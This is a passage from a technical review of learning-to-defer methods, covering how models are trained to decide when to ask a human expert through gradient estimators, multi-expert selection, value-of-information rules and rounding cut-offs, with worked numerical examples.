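If π = 0.7 and u = 0.4, the two logits are 0.85 and −0.41. Their sum, 0.44, is positive, so with a strict draw the system would ask the human. The relaxed decision s is 0.61 at τ = 1 and 0.99, almost a strict yes, at τ = 0.1. The derivative of s with respect to logit π is s(1 − s)/τ, which falls from 0.24 at τ = 1 to 0.12 at τ = 0.1 and is practically zero at τ = 0.01.

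Low temperatures look worse at this one value of u than they are on average. The table also gives the mean and standard deviation of the derivative over all values of u, calculated from the formula for s. For comparison, the derivative of π with respect to its logit is π(1 − π) = 0.21.

| Temperature τ | s at u = 0.4 | Derivative at u = 0.4 | Mean derivative over all u | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
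| 1 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | almost 0 | 0.21 | 1.9 |

At τ = 0.01, the mean derivative is right, but it comes from a few extreme draws. Only about 2% of draws give a derivative above 0.7, some as large as 25, and most of the rest give almost zero. Training would have long stretches with almost no signal and occasional very large steps. At τ = 1, every draw gives a moderate derivative, but the mean is about a quarter too small, and the average of s is 0.64 instead of 0.70.

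Jang and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which lowering the temperature brings samples closer to strict choices but increases the variance of the gradients. In practice, they start at a high temperature and lower it to a small value above zero. The lowest temperature in one experiment was 0.5, and in another a constant temperature of 1 worked well. Madras and colleagues do not report the temperature they used, so it is unclear how close their training came to strict decisions.

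With the averaged loss, the random draw changes only the slope of the sigmoid, which is always positive. On any single case, the draw therefore affects the size of the policy's gradient but never its direction.

### Straight-through and score-function gradients

The straight-through estimator uses a strict choice to compute the loss and the derivative of the soft choice to compute the gradient. Jang and colleagues offer this version for problems where only discrete values make sense.

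With the averaged loss, the policy's gradient is the same as before, because the loss is linear in s and so has the same slope at 0.61 as at 1. Only the model's training signal differs. After a strict draw, the model gets either its full signal on the slide or none, so at π = 0.7 it gets the correct share of 30% on average. With soft draws at τ = 1, it gets 36%.

The strict choice matters more when another network uses the result. Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, trained one network to describe an image in a string of symbols and another to pick that image out of 128. When they trained with soft symbols and tested with strict ones, the success rate dropped by up to 20%. Soft symbols can carry more information than strict ones, so the networks had learned to rely on information that was missing during testing. A network that combines human and model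 answers could have the same problem.

They used the straight-through version to remove this mismatch. Its gradient is biased, meaning that its average differs from the true gradient. To find out how much this mattered, they estimated the angle between the two. After 400 updates, the angle was below 90 degrees more than 99% of the time, and at such angles a small enough gradient step still lowers the loss.

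The score-function estimator, also called REINFORCE, works without softening the decision. The program draws s as either 0 or 1, records the loss, and multiplies it by s − π, the derivative of the log-probability of the draw with respect to logit π. The average of this product over draws equals the true derivative of the expected loss, so the estimator is unbiased.

Single draws can be very misleading, though. Suppose again that the loss is 0.1 with a query and 0.7 without one, and that π = 0.7. Asking is better, so training should raise π. The true derivative is 0.21 × (0.1 − 0.7) = −0.126. If the program draws "ask", which happens 70% of the time, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.3 = +0.03, and the update lowers π slightly, which is the wrong direction. If it draws "do not ask", the estimate is 0.7 × (−0.7) = −0.49, and the update raises π a lot. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates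 average to the true derivative.

The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as a running average of past losses, from the loss before multiplying. With a baseline of 0.4, the two estimates become −0.09 and −0.21, so both have the right sign. The next table compares the methods on this example.

| Method | Mean derivative | Standard deviation | Losses needed for each case |
|---|---|---|---|
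| Exact average | −0.126 | 0 | both |
| Concrete relaxation, τ = 1 | −0.093 | 0.047 | both |
| Concrete relaxation, τ = 0.1 | −0.125 | 0.33 | both |
| Score function, no baseline | −0.126 | 0.24 | the drawn one |
| Score function, baseline of 0.4 | −0.126 | 0.055 | the drawn one |

A baseline of 0.52 would remove all the variance in this case. But finding that value requires both losses, and a program that has both can compute the exact average directly.

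Published comparisons mostly favor the relaxation, but they test harder problems than a single query. Jang and colleagues trained networks with 200 random binary units to fill in the lower half of handwritten digits from the upper half. The test loss was 72.0 with the score function, 59.3 with the straight-through version of their method and 58.5 with the soft version. MuProp, a score-function method with a more elaborate baseline, reached 58.9, so most of the score function's extra loss on this task came from its poor baseline. On a second task, generating whole digits, the soft version beat MuProp by more, with a loss of 105.0 against 109.7.

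The variance of the score function grows with the number of random choices, and a query policy makes only one per slide. Consistent with this, Havrylov and Titov found that REINFORCE did better than the straight-through estimator when messages were one symbol long, although it usually needed about five times as many updates. They speculate that being unbiased matters more than having low variance in such an easy setting. However, their network chose from 10,000 symbols, far more than the two options a query policy has.

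For some discrete choices, another smooth substitute can work better than the Concrete relaxation (also called Gumbel-softmax). In *Learning Discrete Weights Using the Local Reparameterization Trick*, Shayer, Levi and Fetaya (2017) trained networks whose weights could take only two or three values. They approximated the sum of many random weights with a normal distribution and report much better training than with the Concrete relaxation. Their method doesn't transfer to a single query decision, which has no such sum to approximate. But a deferral probability trained on the averaged loss can get stuck near 0 or 1, where gradients vanish, as many of their probabilities did during training. They improved performance a great deal by adding a very small penalty on extreme values.

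### When is sampling necessary?

Drawing the decision at random is unnecessary when there are two branches and the loss is averaged. The Concrete relaxation already requires both losses, so the program can compute the exact average by weighting them with π and 1 − π. This takes no more computation than drawing s and adds no noise. Madras and colleagues give no reason for preferring a sample.

Sampling the decisions could be useful for the fairness term, a penalty that some experiments add for the gap in error rates between two groups of people. The gap is an absolute difference that depends on all the decisions in a group at once, so its average over random decisions is no longer a sum of one simple term per case. But the main experiment with the sampled model set the weight of this penalty to zero, so the exact average would have worked just as well there.

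Sampling is more useful when the number of possible outcomes is large. A system that may consult any subset of 20 doctors has about a million options, too many to evaluate for every case. The number of possible sequences of decisions grows just as fast. *Neural Bayesian Sequential Routing* (Huang, 2026) uses the straight-through estimator to train a network that selects one specialised subnetwork after another, and applies it to tasks such as clinical triage with a penalty for each piece of evidence. The "experts" in that preprint are neural networks rather than people, but a system that consults several humans in turn would have the same rapid growth in possible paths.

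Missing data are another reason to use the score-function estimator. If the log contains only the answer of whoever handled a case, the program cannot compute both losses, which the exact average and the Concrete relaxation require. The score-function estimator needs only the loss of the option drawn, but it assumes that the current policy made the draw. This is not true of old records in which a manager assigned the cases. Reinforcement learning uses the same estimator for agents that decide when to ask over many steps.

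### Simulated judges and doctors

Madras and colleagues tested learning to defer on two datasets. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend, without treating Black and non-Black defendants differently. Heritage Health contains insurance records, and the task is to predict whether a patient's Charlson Index is above zero, without treating patients over and under 70 differently. The Charlson Index measures other illnesses linked to the risk of death.

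No human answers were available, so the experiments simulated the human with a second neural network that received extra information. On Heritage Health, this was the patient's main diagnosis group. On COMPAS, it was whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend violently, which reveals the correct answer for every defendant who did. No judge could know this, so the COMPAS experiment shows how the method works when a human has private information but provides little evidence about real judges. The simulated human's error rate was 24% on COMPAS and 16% on Heritage Health, compared with 29% and 21% for an ordinary model.

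They created three kinds of decision-maker:

- The high-accuracy decision-maker is the network just described, trained without regard to fairness.
- The highly biased decision-maker is a network that they rewarded during training for a larger gap between groups.
- The inconsistent decision-maker is an accurate network whose answers they flipped with a probability of 30% for one group, defendants below the average age on COMPAS and men on Heritage Health.

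If the network's original errors were evenly spread, the flips would raise its error rate in the affected group to about 40% on COMPAS and 36% on Heritage Health. This decision-maker was less accurate than the model overall but more accurate on the other group.

With the accurate decision-maker, deferral gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than rejection learning. Most of the gain was in fairness, and it was largest for systems that deferred often. Deferral was also better with the biased decision-maker. Deferring systems relied on that decision-maker less and deferred at different rates for the two groups, while rejecting systems behaved the same whichever decision-maker they were paired with.

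The method was designed for an inconsistent decision-maker. At every deferral rate, the system that learned to defer was more accurate than the one that learned to reject. It deferred more cases from the group on which the decision-maker was reliable and fewer from the group on which the decision-maker was unreliable. On COMPAS, roughly the first 40% of deferred cases improved accuracy, while under rejection the first 10% helped little more than the last 10%. The best deferring systems beat both the decision-maker and an ordinary classifier, so a human who is worse than the model overall can still improve the team. These systems also had the highest accuracy on their worst subgroup, so they didn't gain at that subgroup's expense.

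Madras and colleagues report results from the sampled model only for the inconsistent decision-maker. This model defers at test time when π is above 0.5. For the other two decision-makers, they report results from thresholds found by random search, a simpler method that performed similarly with the accurate decision-maker.

The experiments are therefore good evidence, in simulation, for including the human's errors in the loss. They don't support sampling, because both the deferring and the rejecting systems can be trained with random draws, and no experiment compared random draws with the exact average.

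### Choosing among several humans

With several people to choose from, the policy outputs a probability πᵢ for each option, such as "the model answers" or "ask Dr A". To draw an option strictly, the program adds a random number gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ), known as Gumbel noise, to each ln πᵢ and picks the largest total. The relaxation replaces this choice with a softmax, which turns the totals into positive weights that add up to 1:

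weight of option i = exp((ln πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((ln πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

With two options, this is the sigmoid formula again, because the difference between two Gumbel noises has the same distribution as logit u.

Zhang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Complement and to Defer to Multiple Users*, use this relaxation to decide how many people to ask and what to do with their answers. Their system, LECODU, starts from an image classifier trained beforehand. With M people available, a selection network chooses among 2M + 1 options: the classifier alone, the classifier plus 1 to M people, or 1 to M people without the classifier. A second network then combines the selected answers into a final prediction. The program picks the people at random, so the selection network learns how many people to ask about each case but not which ones.

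Each human answer adds a penalty of one unit, and the program weights the penalties by the probabilities. Suppose three people are available and the selection network gives the classifier alone a probability of 0.7 and each of the other six options 0.05. The expected number of human answers is 0.05 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 1 + 2 + 3) = 0.6.

The temperature is 5, which is very high. In the same example without the noise, the softmax would reduce the weight of the favourite option from 0.70 to 0.22 and give each of the others 0.13. If the program passes these soft weights on, the second network trains on a mixture of all seven options, although it will receive only one of them when the system is used. The same mismatch hurt Havrylov and Titov's soft symbols. A straight-through version would avoid it. Zhang and colleagues write the selection as a strict choice in their equations but call the relaxation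 a continuous approximation, so it is unclear which version they used. They report higher accuracy than earlier methods with the same number of human answers, on photographs and on slides of colon tissue.

Several of the same researchers dropped the random draw in their next system, CL2DC, described in *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). CL2DC also has 2M + 1 options, but the options now name particular people, each of whom either answers alone or has their answer combined with the model's. The program computes the loss of every option and averages the losses, weighted by the selection probabilities. This extends the exact average from the two-branch case to more branches. Even with the eight annotators in one dataset, there are only 17 options, so the calculation takes little compute.

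The CL2DC paper criticizes LECODU's query cost rather than its use of sampling. Small changes to the cost's weight often made training collapse, so that the classifier handled either all of the cases or none. A plausible reason is that the humans were better than the classifier by a similar margin on most cases, so a cost just below that margin would send nearly every case to them and a cost just above it would send almost none. CL2DC instead sets a target for the average probability of using the classifier alone and adds a penalty if the average falls short. With a target of 0.6 and an actual average of 0.5, the penalty is 0.1² = 0.01 times a factor that rises at each training step. CL2DC was more accurate than LECODU at the same share of automated cases, but it also chooses specific people, so the comparison doesn't show what removing the random draw contributed.

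The combined-prediction loss also extends to several people. Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, describe a system by Hemmer and colleagues that gives the model and each person a weight. The probability of the true label is the model's own probability times its weight, plus the weights of all the people who gave the right answer. Training minimises the log loss of that sum, and after training, whichever of the model and the people has the largest weight gives the answer. Verma and colleagues prove that this loss is inconsistent and propose alternatives, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes later work that also uses surrogate losses. Soft blending is still used in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which studies models that predict human-readable concepts and then derive the label from them. In its joint training,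 each concept is a weighted sum of the human's value and the model's.

Nearly all of these methods need every person's answer to every training case. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) argues that such data rarely exist. If every analyst in a fraud team of ten reviewed every deferred case, the team could handle only a tenth as many. The paper suggests reinforcement learning, which is designed for partial information. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* keeps the usual training set-up but allows for missing human answers and controls how much work each person receives. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) learns people's accuracy while the system is running, from delayed feedback on only some of the cases.

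The people in the log may also differ from those on duty later. Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen (2026), in *L2CU*, group annotators by the mistakes they tend to make and train one model for each group. A new person labels a small test set, and the program matches them to a group. Choosing the single most likely group worked better than blending the groups by probability. The program makes this choice after training, so it needs neither a gradient nor the relaxation.

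## Can the soft decision be computed from what the human's answer is worth?

In the systems described so far, a neural network outputs the soft query weight directly. Wilder and colleagues also built a system that estimates what the human's answer would be worth and calculates the weight from that estimate.

Decision theory has a standard measure of what the human's answer is worth, called the value of information. It is the expected utility of answering after hearing the human, minus the expected utility of answering now. The system should query the human when this difference is greater than the query cost.

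An answer can be informative and still have no value in this sense. Suppose 90% of slides of some type show cancer. If the pathologist says "cancer", the probability rises to 98%, and if she says "no cancer", it falls to 60%. The system should answer "cancer" in both cases, so asking her cannot make it more accurate. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, describe an assistant choosing between two flights on the same airline. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but would not help with the choice, while asking about an arrival deadline might.

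### Three models and one comparison

Wilder and colleagues trace the approach to *Combining Human and Machine Intelligence in Large-scale Crowdsourcing* (Kamar, Hacker and Horvitz, 2012). That paper used probabilistic models, learned from data, to combine volunteers' and computers' classifications of galaxies, predict how volunteers would behave, and guide decisions on hiring them.

The version by Wilder and colleagues has three neural networks:

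- The label model, p(y | x), predicts the truth from the input.
- The human model, p(h | x), predicts what the pathologist would say about the slide.
- The updated label model, p(y | x, h), predicts the truth from the input and her answer.

The system needs the human model because it must decide whether to ask before it knows what she will say. It considers each possible answer in turn, works out how well it could do after hearing it, and weights the results by how likely each answer is. With a for the system's final answer, the two quantities are

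U_now = max over a of Σ_y p(y | x) · u(y, a)

U_ask = Σ_h p(h | x) · [max over a of Σ_y p(y | x, h) · u(y, a)] − c

The fixed value-of-information method trains each network separately on its own prediction task. After training, the system asks the human whenever U_ask is greater than U_now.

This comparison works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 0.6 happen about 60% of the time. Suppose the label model gives its answers a probability of 0.95 on slides where it is right only 60% of the time, while asking the pathologist would give 90% accuracy at a cost of 0.1. The system compares 0.95 with 0.90 − 0.1 = 0.80 and never asks, although asking would gain 0.2 per slide. Neural networks are often overconfident, so Wilder and colleagues add Platt scaling to each network. This passes the network's raw score through a sigmoid, with its slope and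 position fitted so that the probabilities match the observed frequencies.

### Training the three models together

The fixed method has the same weakness as other fixed training, because its label model is trained without information about which slides the pathologist will handle. The joint value-of-information method keeps the three networks but trains them on one team loss. Gradient descent cannot train through the strict comparison between U_ask and U_now, so the program replaces it with a soft one. It also softens the maxima, because a strict maximum has a derivative almost everywhere but passes a gradient only to the best answer.

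For each training slide, the program goes through these steps:

1. It computes the expected utility of every possible final answer under the label model. Instead of taking the largest, it takes a weighted average, with a softmax of the utilities as the weights, so better answers count for more. This is the softened U_now.
2. It does the same under the updated label model for each answer the pathologist might give, then averages the results using the human model's probabilities. This is the softened U_ask.
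3. It applies a softmax to the two values, q = exp(U_ask) / (exp(U_ask) + exp(U_now)), which is the sigmoid of U_ask − U_now.
4. It puts q into the combined-prediction loss, ℓ(y, q · p(y | x, h) + (1 − q) · p(y | x)) + c·q, where h is now the pathologist's logged answer.
5. It updates all three networks by gradient descent, averaging over a small batch of slides.

During these updates, gradients pass through the calibration layers to the networks, but the layers' own parameters stay fixed. Every t steps, the program refits them by Platt's method. If gradient descent could adjust them, it would set them to whatever values lowered the team loss, even if the probabilities no longer matched the frequencies.

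The logged answer appears only in the fourth step. The first three use the input alone, as a query policy must.

### A worked case

Suppose the label model gives a slide a 0.6 probability of cancer. The updated model raises this to 0.9 if the pathologist says "cancer" and lowers it to 0.1 if she says "no cancer". The three models are consistent if she says "cancer" 62.5% of the time, because 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.6. A correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0.

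The system is right 60% of the time if it answers now and 90% of the time if it hears from the human first, whatever she says. Her answer is therefore worth exactly 0.3, and the system should ask whenever the penalty for asking is below that.

In the softened calculation, the expected utilities of the two possible answers are 0.6 and 0.4. Their softmax weights are 0.55 and 0.45, so the softened U_now is 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.51. After either human answer, the utilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the weights are 0.69 and 0.31, and the softened U_ask is 0.65. The difference is 0.14, which is less than half the true value of 0.3. As a result, q is only 0.54.

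On the earlier slide, where her answer could not change the decision, the same calculation gives q = 0.505. So the soft weight is nearly the same for a very useful question and a worthless one.

### Why the weight stays near one half

As printed, the algorithm never trains on anything close to a yes-or-no decision. With utilities between 0 and 1, the difference between U_ask and U_now lies between −1 and 1, so q lies between 0.27 and 0.73. The range is narrower in the simplest case, with two labels and a utility of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The softened value is then 0.5 when the model is guessing and 0.73 when it is certain, which keeps q between about 0.44 and 0.56. For the five galaxy types in Wilder and colleagues' other dataset, the range is about 0.45 to 0.55.

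Wilder and colleagues do not discuss these limits, which follow from the formulas. Adding a temperature would remove them. Dividing the utilities by a temperature of 0.1 inside each softmax has the same effect on q as multiplying every utility by 10. The table shows the worked case for different factors, with the softened values converted back to the original scale.

| Factor | Softened U_now | Softened U_ask | q |
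|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as printed) | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.998 |
| Exact rule | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1 |

The exact rule gives the same decisions whether a hospital measures utility in correct diagnoses or in hundredths of one, as long as it converts the penalty for asking to the same unit. The softened rule's decisions depend on the unit, so the choice of unit becomes a hidden hyperparameter in training.

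Wilder and colleagues print the same algorithm in the preprint and the conference version, and neither mentions a temperature or any other scaling. Wilder's publication list links to code for several other papers but not for this one, and there seems to be no public repository that would show whether their program used scaling. The paper's explanation of the algorithm refers to line numbers that don't match the printed version. They may have revised the algorithm after writing the text, and the program they ran may have differed from both.

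The query cost raises a similar doubt, because the fixed method subtracts c from U_ask, but the printed joint algorithm includes c only in the loss. Without c in U_ask, asking never looks worse than not asking. If the three models agree with one another, there are two labels and the utility is the simple one, q is at least 0.5 on every slide, however expensive the pathologist is. The cost can lower q only by changing the networks' probabilities so that her answer looks less valuable, which conflicts with keeping those probabilities calibrated.

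Subtracting c in the third step would not be enough by itself. The softened gain in the worked case is 0.14, so at a cost of 0.2 the soft weight would be just below one half, although under the exact rule the system should ask. With a factor of 10, the softened gain is 0.32, close to the true gain of 0.3.

A weight near one half also affects what the networks learn. In the worked case, the blended probability of cancer is 0.76 after the pathologist says "cancer" and 0.33 after she says "no cancer", while the true frequencies are 0.9 and 0.1. Gradient descent can bring the blend closer to these frequencies by making the updated label model more extreme than it should be, and the periodic refit then has to undo this. The refit should also limit the distortion that training on a blend causes in the model's own output. But Platt scaling fits only one slope and one position for all slides, so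 it cannot correct opposite errors on different types of slide.

Even when q hardly moves, the combined loss still trains the label model hardest on slides where the pathologist's answer doesn't help. Suppose q is 0.5 and the label model assigns the true label a probability of 0.2. Under log loss, the derivative with respect to that probability is −0.9 if the updated model assigns the true label 0.9, and −3.3 if it assigns 0.1. This may be why Wilder and colleagues saw the joint models' errors shift away from the human's, even if they ran the algorithm exactly as printed.

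### What the three models are good for

Wilder and colleagues present the structure mainly as a good starting point. A policy network that outputs q directly must learn from scratch when a question is useful. Three separately trained and calibrated models already give a sensible query rule, which joint training only has to adjust.

The updated label model can also override the pathologist's answer, for example by favouring cancer after she says "no cancer" on a slide with the kind of tumour she tends to miss.

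The fixed version uses the cost and the utilities only in the final comparison. A hospital that decides to count a missed cancer twice as heavily can change one number and keep all three networks. The joint version loses much of this flexibility because its networks were trained for a particular cost and loss.

The human model is also easier to trust in the fixed version, where the program trains it to predict what the pathologist says. In the joint loss, the human model affects only q, and no term rewards it for predicting her answers correctly. If one of her possible answers would settle the case and the other would not, training can raise q by making the decisive answer look more likely than it is. Refitting the calibrator keeps the human model's probabilities right on average, but a model that always predicted her overall rate of "cancer" answers would also be right on average. Wilder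 and colleagues do not report how accurate the human model was after joint training.

Computing the decision this way requires a larger system, which has to estimate three distributions from the same logs. In the case of CAMELYON16, those logs are small. The system also needs calibration, and it has to evaluate every answer the human might give. This is easy with two diagnoses or five galaxy types, but impossible for a written report or a reply in a conversation, where a program can only sample some of the possible answers.

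### Learning the value directly

An alternative is to train one network to predict the value of information. In *Deep Value of Information Estimators for Collaborative Human-Machine Information Gathering*, which predates the work by Wilder and colleagues, Lore, Sweet and colleagues (2015) trained a convolutional network to estimate the value of a human observer's report and used it to schedule questions during a robot's search. They aimed to make the calculation fast enough to run during the search without overloading the person.

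No later paper appears to have reused the softened maxima, but several use the same comparison of utilities to learn when to ask. The closest is *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025). Its system has a standard model that sees x, an enriched model that sees x and the human's input, and a selector that chooses between them. It has no human model, because the selector learns to predict from x alone when the enriched model will do better. Joint training uses a form of the averaged loss and measures each model's error as 1 minus the probability it gives the correct answer, so the error on any one example is at most 1.

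They prove that, for any given pair of models, the best selector asks when the expected drop in loss exceeds a threshold set by the query budget. If humans can take 20% of cases, the system should ask about the 20% where the drop is largest. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* derives a similar rule for extra information shown to an expert, which is worth acquiring exactly when it reduces the expert's expected loss by more than its fee.

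Pugnana and colleagues also show how much a system can lose by only repeating the human's answer. In their example, two yes-or-no facts determine which of four labels is correct. The model sees one fact and the human sees the other, so each is right half the time. Deferral therefore can't do better than 50%, while a model that receives the human's fact is always right.

Their results on real data are more modest. On about 4,400 chest X-rays, the enriched model did no better than ordinary deferral when the human input was a plain diagnosis. This fits Wilder and colleagues' finding that a separate network for using the human's answer added little. When the input was the share of physicians who saw each of four conditions, accuracy rose by up to about 5%. But at least three physicians had read each image, so each query of this kind relies on several people's work.

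### Value that changes during training

When a language-model assistant asks a question, the human usually supplies a missing detail and the assistant then acts on it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) values a question by the expected reward of acting as soon as the answer arrives. *Value of Information* (2026) compares a similar rule with a confidence threshold. In one of its medical dialogues, the assistant's confidence rose from 30% to 60% after another question, which would have brought it closer to stopping under a confidence threshold. But the estimated value of information rose from 0.34 to 2.15, so further questions seemed most valuable at that point.

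CLEAT trains both the estimate of value and the assistant that uses the answers. From a point in a conversation, with a hidden user goal, it runs the rest of the task several times with a particular question and several times without it. The difference in average success is the measured value of the question. A small network, the controller, learns to predict this value, and the same results train the assistant. In use, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted value and asks it if that value is above zero. No step needs a soft query weight, because the program tries both asking and not asking.

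To test whether the value of a question changes as the assistant learns, Huang and colleagues froze the controller after its initial training and kept training the assistant. Average scores fell by 1.27 to 6.70 points across six test settings. This supports the reasoning behind joint training, that an estimate of the human's value made for an untrained model soon goes out of date. They also compared their approach, CLEAT, with a rule adapted from *Value of Information* that estimates the value of a question without training the assistant. On a travel-planning test, the rule raised a small model's success rate from 27% to 49%, while CLEAT raised it to 64%. On another test, the rule lowered the success rate from 49% to 39%. All the users were simulated, and the method has to replay the same conversation many times, which is difficult with real people.

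*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with learning the value of an answer from live queries. Suppose a weather forecaster's predictions are always too high by the same amount. They are very useful once corrected, but a system that hasn't yet learned the correction may estimate that they aren't worth the fee, because their uncorrected errors are large. If it then stops asking, it never gets the data it needs to learn the correction. The paper's algorithm therefore adds a bonus for asking an expert while that expert's corrected error could still be low. Full logs of human answers avoid the problem, because the updated label model can learn from every training slide, including those on which the current policy wouldn't ask.

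## How is the soft decision turned back into yes or no?

During training, a system can give the pathologist's answer a weight of 0.3, blend it with its own prediction, and score the result. In the clinic, it must decide whether to ask her before it knows her answer. A rounding rule turns the soft query weight into this yes-or-no decision. Which rule is used matters little if training pushes the weights close to 0 or 1, but the combined-prediction loss leaves them in between whenever the human is informative but fallible.

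Madras and colleagues defer when the probability of asking is above 0.5. This suits their averaged loss because the best weight for any input is 0 or 1, so after successful training almost any cut-off gives the same decisions. Under the combined loss, the weight measures how far the human's answer moves the probability of cancer, so there is no particular reason to set the cut-off at 0.5.

A system could also ask at random, with probability q. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) mentions both a cut-off and random choice for the related problem of a model that may decline to answer. On slides where the model is right 50% of the time and the pathologist 65%, the best weight is 0.3, as derived earlier. Asking at random with q = 0.3 then gives an accuracy of 0.3 × 65% + 0.7 × 50% = 54.5%. A cut-off at 0.5 would mean never asking on these slides, which gives 50%, while always asking gives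 65%.

### A cut-off that depends on the model's confidence

Wilder and colleagues call a fixed cut-off naive and use a different rule. Let M be the highest probability that the model gives to any label. The system asks if

(1 − q) · M < q

Solving for q gives

q > M / (1 + M)

This cut-off rises with the model's confidence. With K classes, M lies between 1/K and 1, so the cut-off lies between 1/(K + 1) and 1/2. It ranges from 0.33 to 0.5 for the two diagnoses and from 0.17 to 0.5 for the five galaxy types. The system therefore asks whenever a fixed cut-off of 0.5 would make it ask, and in some other cases where the model is unsure.

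The justification starts from an ideal case in which the system can always get the human's answer without penalty. The system would then blend her answer with the model's prediction and output the label with the highest blended probability. Her label gets at least q from her answer, while any other label gets at most (1 − q) · M from the model. If q is larger than (1 − q) · M, the system outputs her label whichever one she chooses, so it should ask her.

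The argument is valid, but it gives a sufficient condition for her answer to decide the result, not a necessary one. It ignores the probability that the model itself gives to her label. Suppose the model prefers "cancer" with probability M and the pathologist says "no cancer". Her label gets q + (1 − q)(1 − M), and the model's preferred label gets (1 − q)M. Her label wins if

q / (1 − q) > 2M − 1

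which is the same as q > 1 − 1/(2M). Wilder and colleagues' rule requires q/(1 − q) to be above M, which is a stricter condition unless M is 1.

| Model's confidence M | Fixed cut-off | Cut-off of Wilder and colleagues | Exact cut-off for two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
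| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With more classes, whether the volunteer's answer decides the result can depend on which class she names. Suppose the model gives five galaxy types the probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.06 and 0.04, and q is 0.25. If she names the second type, that type scores 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.475 and beats the model's top type, which scores 0.375. If she names the third type, that type scores 0.325 and loses. The system cannot determine in advance which will happen.

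### How much the published rules miss

With two classes, no penalty for asking, and q and the model at their best values, the exact condition also identifies when asking is useful. The blended probability then equals the true frequency of cancer after each answer, so asking raises accuracy whenever the answer can change which diagnosis is more likely.

On the slides with q = 0.3 and M = 0.5, the exact cut-off is 0, so the system should ask. Under the rule of Wilder and colleagues, the system compares 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 with 0.3 and does not ask. It also does not ask with a cut-off of 0.5. Both rules leave accuracy at 50%, whereas asking would raise it to 65%.

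More generally, if the model can only guess and the pathologist is right with probability a, the best weight is 2a − 1. A cut-off at 0.5 therefore sends these slides to her only if she is right more than 75% of the time. The rule of Wilder and colleagues lowers this threshold to 67%, but asking her would help whenever she is right more than 50% of the time.

The cut-off does need to vary with the model's confidence, though. On the earlier slides where the probability of cancer is 98% if the pathologist says "cancer" and 60% if she says "no cancer", her answer never changes the decision, so asking is worthless. Yet the best weight is 0.98 − 0.60 = 0.38, which is higher than the 0.3 on the slides where asking adds 15 percentage points. No fixed cut-off can therefore select the useful query and reject the worthless one. The rule of Wilder and colleagues correctly rejects the worthless query,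 because M is 0.97 there and the weight of 0.38 is below their cut-off of 0.49. Their cut-off varies in the right direction, but by too little for the other slides.

The exact condition is also incomplete as a rule because it leaves out the query cost. With M at 0.5, it would keep sending slides to the 65% pathologist until the cost reached 0.3 and her weight fell to zero, although asking stops being worthwhile at a cost of 0.15. Wilder and colleagues' rule has no cost term, so the cost can affect the decision only through the trained networks. However, they choose among models trained with different cost weightings, and could end up with one whose weights happen to suit the rounding rule.

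### The best rule for a fixed model

Okati and colleagues avoid these difficulties by asking which yes-or-no rule is best for a given model. They prove that if humans can take at most a share b of the cases, the best policy asks when

expected model loss − expected human loss > t

for a single threshold t, which is never negative. Both expectations are for cases with the same input x.

Compared with letting the model answer every case, handing a case to the human lowers the total loss by exactly this difference and uses one unit of the budget. The best use of the budget is therefore to hand over the cases with the largest differences, stopping when the budget runs out or the differences are no longer positive. Random decisions cannot do better, because they could only replace a case with a larger difference by one with a smaller difference.

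A system that is penalized c for each query should ask when the difference is above c, so a budget that produces a threshold of 0.2 leads to the same decisions as a penalty of 0.2 per query.

For each of ten slides, the table shows the chance that the model makes an error and the chance that the pathologist does. The query budget is 20%, or two slides.

| Slide | Model's error | Pathologist's error | Difference |
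|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| E | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| F | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| G | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| H | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| I | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| J | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 |

The model alone would make 2.58 errors on average. Slides A and B have the two largest differences, so any threshold from 0.15 up to just below 0.25 selects them and lowers the expected number of errors by 0.60, to 1.98. A system that used only the model's uncertainty would send C and F to the pathologist, who is not much better than the model on them, and would make 2.40 errors. With an unlimited budget, the threshold is 0 and she reads every slide except I and J. The team then makes 1.62 errors, compared with 1.85 if she read all ten.

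### Predicting the difference in use

The table assumes the error rates are known. During training, the program can compute both losses from the logs and sort the slides, but for a new patient it has neither the true label nor the human's answer. Okati and colleagues therefore train a second network, after the model is finished, to predict from the input alone the yes-or-no decisions the program made on the training cases. Their training method keeps those decisions strictly yes or no throughout, but the second network outputs a number between 0 and 1, so it needs a cut-off too.

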